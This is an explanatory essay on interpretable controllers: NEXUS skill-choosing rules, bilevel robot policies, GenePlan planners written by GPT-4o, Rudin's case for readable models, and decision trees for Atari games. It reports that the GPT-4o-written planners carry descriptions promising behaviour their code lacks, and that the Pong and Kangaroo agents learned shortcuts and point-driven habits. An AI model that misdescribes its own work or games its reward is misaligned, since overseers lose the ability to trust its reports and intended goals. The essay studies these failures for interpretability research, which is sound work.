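### Rules that choose among neural skills

Rules for every small movement can become too long to read. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, therefore use rules only to choose among *skills*, which are neural networks that each have their own training reward. They call the system NEXUS. One of their tests is the video game Seaquest, where the player's submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for air. The rules, which run again at every step, amount to this list:

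```
if oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard then surface
else if an enemy is close then fight
else if a diver is available then rescue divers
else fight
```

Emunds and colleagues require that no two conditions hold in the same state, so that a reader can trace every choice to a single rule. Only the effective conditions meet this requirement, since the printed ones can overlap when oxygen is low and an enemy is close. The submarine fights a nearby enemy if it has enough oxygen and still has divers to collect, but the second line mentions neither oxygen nor divers. The last line also runs the fighting skill when no enemy is close, so a skill's name doesn't reliably describe what the submarine is doing.

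In another version of NEXUS, the rules only limit the options, and a neural network chooses among them. Fighting is always allowed, and low oxygen adds surfacing as an option. The first version has to surface when oxygen is low, while this one may keep fighting if the network estimates that doing so will earn more points.

Emunds and colleagues measured how hard the rules are to follow, and compared them with NUDGE, an earlier system with rules for individual actions:

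| System | Rules | Conditions | Average checks per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, rules choose the skill | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, rules narrow the choice | 2 | 3 | 2.50 |

By these measures, the version in the last row is the easiest to follow, but its rules explain the least. The measures leave out all the neural networks, including the one that makes the final choice. Emunds and colleagues say that the rules explain why a skill runs but not how it acts, and they haven't yet tested whether people understand the agents.

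A reader of the first version knows that the submarine will run its surfacing skill when oxygen is low, but not whether it will surface in time, because that depends on the network. The reader can also read the skill's reward, which a language model helped write from the game's manual, but the reward shows only what training encouraged.

*Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* shows that a robot's behaviour can fall far short of its rules. The rules choose actions such as picking up an object, and a neural network with fewer than 33,000 parameters works out the movements. Without the movements, the rules solved problems with 10,000 blocks within seconds. The complete system, trained on problems with three objects, solved 79% of problems with one to ten objects. Success rates in the eight test environments ranged from 54% to 99%, and the researchers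 traced many of the failures to the neural network.

Proving that the rules solve a problem doesn't show that the trained low-level policy will carry them out. The paper proves that rules learned from a suitable set of demonstrations solve every high-level problem of a certain kind, much as Chen and colleagues did for MOOSE. It then assumes that whenever rules solve the high-level problem, there is a low-level policy that moves the robot to carry them out. It doesn't show that training will find that policy.

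The rules also depend on a *labelling function*, which turns measurements into facts such as "the gripper is empty". If one of these facts is wrong, a reader who knows the true situation will predict an action that the robot doesn't take.

### Programs written by a language model

A neural network can also write a controller without being part of it. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to write planners in Python. The method resembles L2Plan, except that the language model combines and alters the planners. It keeps ten planners at a time and prompts the model to improve on them. Separate software checks the resulting plans, and the planners that produce the shortest plans are kept for the next round. The process runs for ten rounds.

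The final planners solved all 240 test problems in eight domains, taking about half a second per problem. Their plans averaged 0.91 on a scale where 1 means the shortest plan any tested method found. A search planner with up to 30 minutes per problem averaged 0.93.

Nobody can fully explain from GPT-4o's weights why it wrote a particular line of code. Meaningful names clearly helped it, because when the researchers replaced them with labels such as "action1", the planners it wrote solved nothing. But the finished code runs without the model, so a person can check it without knowing where the ideas came from.

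Murray and colleagues call the planners interpretable but didn't test this on readers. Each planner begins with a description in English, which the computer ignores, so it can be as wrong about the code as extracted rules can be about a network. The extended version of *GenePlan* prints the planners, and at least three of the descriptions promise something that the code doesn't do:

| Domain | Promise in the description | What the code does |
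| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiking | estimates the direct distance to the goal | uses 1 as the estimate everywhere |
| Gripper | uses the robot's grippers efficiently | carries one ball at a time, although the robot has two grippers |
| Ferry | groups cars that have the same destination | tries to count such cars, but always gets 0 |

In the gripper domain, this planner takes seven actions to move two balls from the robot's room to another room. Using both grippers would take five.

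The ferry mistake is much harder to see. The code counts the cars in a list while Python is sorting it, and the standard version of Python treats a list as empty during sorting. Someone who doesn't know this will think the line works.

The hiking planner can also choose a longer route than necessary, although it is described as minimising the number of actions. The code slightly favours trails by counting a step as 1.9 on a trail and 2 elsewhere, so 21 steps on a trail total 39.9, which is less than the 40 for 20 steps off it.

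GenePlan scores planners only on whether their plans work and how short the plans are. A false description does not lower a planner's score, so it can remain through every round alongside good code.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

If a description can be wrong about a controller, a natural response is to use only controllers that people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes this case for models in areas such as medicine and criminal justice. Her argument has four main premises:

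1. A separate model that explains an unreadable one will sometimes be wrong about it.
2. Even when the two agree, the explanation may give the wrong reasons.
3. A readable model can usually perform just as well.
4. When mistakes are costly, a readable model is worth the extra effort.

She proposes banning unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable alternatives are.

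Rudin supports the first premise by arguing that an explanation that always matched the original model could replace it. If explanations are right 90% of the time, one in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which. This is a good reason not to rely on any single explanation, but an imperfect one can still reveal a problem to investigate, as happened with the diabetes tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted. The rules for the eight-parameter network are an exception to the premise, but they fit Rudin's reasoning because they make the network unnecessary.

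Rudin supports the second premise with the example of models that predict whether someone will be arrested again. Many of them use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the available data. A separate model could make nearly the same predictions from race, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the original uses race too. The premise is hard to dispute for any explanation that only imitates outputs, but it doesn't apply to rules derived from the network's own calculations.

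The third premise is the most controversial. Rudin points out that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on data with meaningful features. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, takes more than 130 inputs. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team correct its data, which improved predictions much more. Bastani and colleagues disagree, and say that readable models are often somewhat less accurate.

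In planning domains with well-chosen predicates, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. L2Plan's and PG3's lists solved all their test problems. But neural networks can do equally well there. Toyer and colleagues trained one on 50 blocks-world problems with eight to ten blocks, and it solved all 18,300 test problems, some with 50 blocks. At least in the blocks world, a readable policy doesn't seem to solve fewer problems.

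The premise is weaker for tasks that begin with perception. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, though she believes researchers can make even those models partly readable without losing accuracy. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained decision trees that did about as well as deep networks, or better, on nine Atari games. But the trees received the positions of objects from software that reads the game's memory, while the deep networks worked from the screen. People had also removed unhelpful inputs and, in some games, added rewards. The trees therefore show that the decisions can be readable when separate software has already located the objects.

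Open-ended tasks are also difficult because nobody can list all the necessary predicates in advance. None of the rule learners described here can replace a language model for writing software, and GenePlan itself depends on one. Rudin's proposed rule would still allow unreadable models for such tasks, since it would ban them only where an equally good readable model exists.

A readable policy can fail because the task is hard rather than because the policy is readable. GenePlan solved no problems in Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push can make the goal unreachable. Toyer and colleagues couldn't train a reliable neural network for it either, and they note that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so a fast policy that always works probably doesn't exist in any format.

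On the fourth premise, Rudin admits that readable models can take a lot of expertise and computing time. Finding the best balance between accuracy and length is generally a hard problem, but the program that found the three-rule list took less than a minute on the Florida data. She considers business incentives a bigger obstacle, because a company can charge for a secret model's predictions but can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

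Lipton denies that rule lists, decision trees or linear models are understandable just because of their form. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares such models, likewise treats the mental effort of tracing a decision as a strict limit. MOOSE's 2,450 rules for Rovers probably exceed that limit, while the eight-parameter network is within it. Rudin partly agrees, because she says that interpretability has no single definition and depends on the field. Her argument therefore supports using a model that its readers can understand, whether or not it is a rule list.

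### What rules reveal about a controller's aims

People often read a controller's rules to find out whether it has learned the intended task or a shortcut that happened to work in training. Delfosse and colleagues found such a shortcut in their decision tree for the video game Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree based its moves on the vertical distance between its paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

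The shortcut works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, so their heights have a correlation above 99%. The researchers noticed this only after reading the tree and looking more closely at the game.

To test their reading, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The tree's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the scores of deep networks that play from the screen. The usual explanations for those networks, *importance maps* that highlight the parts of the screen that affect a decision, had looked reassuring because they marked the ball and both paddles. When the researchers removed the opponent from the tree-based agents' inputs, the agents learned to play well whether or not the opponent was visible.

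Reading the tree revealed the shortcut in the tree-based agent because the tree chose that agent's actions. The deep networks were separate agents with different inputs, so reading the tree could only suggest that they had the same weakness. The evidence that they did came from the experiment with the invisible opponent.

Reading the rules also doesn't reveal why training produced them. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch. A reader of their trees can see what triggers a punch, but not that the scoring system led to the habit. A vocabulary that couldn't describe the route to the top might have produced the same behaviour. Delfosse and colleagues knew how the game awards points, so they added a reward for getting closer to the joey, and the new agents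 completed the level. Lipton treats understanding the learning method as a separate kind of transparency.

Planning lists are more informative about aims than these trees are, because their rules refer to the goal. A reader can check which parts of a goal the rules deal with. For example, no rule in L2Plan's briefcase list deals with a destination for the briefcase itself.

Imitated rules are much weaker evidence that a controller has no unwanted behaviour. Suppose a network does something harmful in one of every 100,000 states. If a researcher extracts rules from 10,000 randomly chosen states, the sample has about a 90% chance of containing no such state, and the rules will then probably not show the behaviour. In a system like NEXUS, the trigger could be inside one of the neural skills, where reading the rules would not reveal it.

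The Pong tree also doesn't show that a more capable system could take this form. Delfosse and colleagues gave their agents ready-made relations, such as the distance between two objects. Without these relations, the trees did worse on six of the nine games, while a neural version did noticeably worse on only one, because a network can work out such relations for itself. The researchers add that games with mazes, such as Ms. Pac-Man, need concepts their system lacks. If a task needs more concepts than people can define, a neural network may have to supply them, and the printed rules would then be only part of the controller.
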